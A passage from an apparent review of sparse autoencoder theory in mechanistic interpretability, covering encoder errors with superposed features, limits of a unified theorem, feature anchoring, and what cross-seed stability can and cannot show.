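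The condition on dot products is restrictive because it limits the result to 2n features in n dimensions, or 1,536 for Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions. Language model activations also usually appear to contain many features at once.

When several features are active, even the optimal autoencoder can return the wrong code. Cui and colleagues give an example with three directions in a plane, 120° apart, and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0). Part of this error is unavoidable, because the three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength does not change x. The non-negative code with the smallest L1 norm is therefore (0.4, 0.2, 0), and even an exact solver cannot recover the true strengths. The one-pass encoder adds a second error by returning 0 instead of 0.2 for the second feature. As a remedy, Cui and colleagues reweight the reconstruction loss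 to give less weight to dimensions where many features interfere.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to autoencoders with separate encoder and decoder weights and to related models that predict one layer from another. It also assumes non-negative, sparse features and omits biases and the L1 penalty. It approximates the full loss using only cases in which a feature occurs alone. This approximate loss is zero whenever the autoencoder reconstructs every isolated feature, however many atoms it uses.

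Wrong atoms can therefore give zero loss, as in the earlier TopK example, where atoms at −10° and 100° reconstructed features at 0° and 90°. With those atoms, the coefficients for each feature add up to 1.23, while with the correct atoms they add up to 1. The L1 penalty, which the theorem omits, would favour the correct dictionary in this case, so the theorem does not show that the full L1 objective has the same ambiguity.

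The theorem also guarantees a close approximation only when q, the average number of active features, is well below 1. The error is at most q²C, where C is the largest possible loss on any input, so at q = 1 the bound is no better than C itself. The benchmark that Tang and colleagues built has 1,000 features, each active about 1 per cent of the time, so its q is about 10, well outside the range where the bound is useful.

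Tang and colleagues' analysis suggests how training runs can get stuck at different points. In one example, a single feature of the autoencoder responds to two true features and reconstructs their average, while a second feature stays dead. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the loss while the set of active features stays fixed. They prove that many such points exist. They also found that resetting dead features lowered the final loss of an autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B.

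Tang and colleagues' proposed solution, feature anchoring, pulls some encoder and decoder directions towards known features. On the benchmark, TopK recovered 84.9 per cent of the remaining features without anchors and 87.6 per cent with them, where recovery means a similarity above 0.95. The method needs reliable features to start from. For image embeddings, they used class averages as substitutes. Nobody knows whether the image model represents those averages as separate features.

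### What stability can establish

If there is one true dictionary and every run recovers it, the runs must agree, so stability is necessary for the claim that training recovers the real features. Suppose two learned atoms each have a cosine of 0.95 with the same true direction. Each is then about 18° away from it, so they are at most about 36° apart and have a cosine of at least about 0.81 with each other. If their cosine is lower, at least one of them must be less accurate than assumed.

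The requirement that features recur across runs is weaker for a single feature in a single run. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 atoms on artificial data with 80 true features. The atoms that best matched the true features had an average similarity to them of 0.95, but the average similarity between runs was only 0.77. The lower figure includes the surplus atoms, which can differ between runs even if every run finds all the true features. With too few atoms, runs can also capture different subsets of the true features. A feature that appears in only one run may therefore be real, but that one appearance is not good evidence that it is.

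Stable features can also be wrong. Provided that no two directions have equal variance, principal component analysis gives the same ones every time, whether or not the network uses them. In absorption, the L1 objective can be lower with an atom that mixes a parent feature with its child, and better optimisation then makes the runs converge on the mixed atom. On Pythia, AbsTopK was the most stable design but did slightly worse than the other three on three of four tests of how useful the features were.

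Testing whether the network uses a feature requires interventions. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the corresponding behaviour, and whether its effects are limited to that concept. A feature the network uses may still fail the removal test if other features carry the same information. They also recommend reporting stability across seeds and describing a set of SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition instead of the true one.
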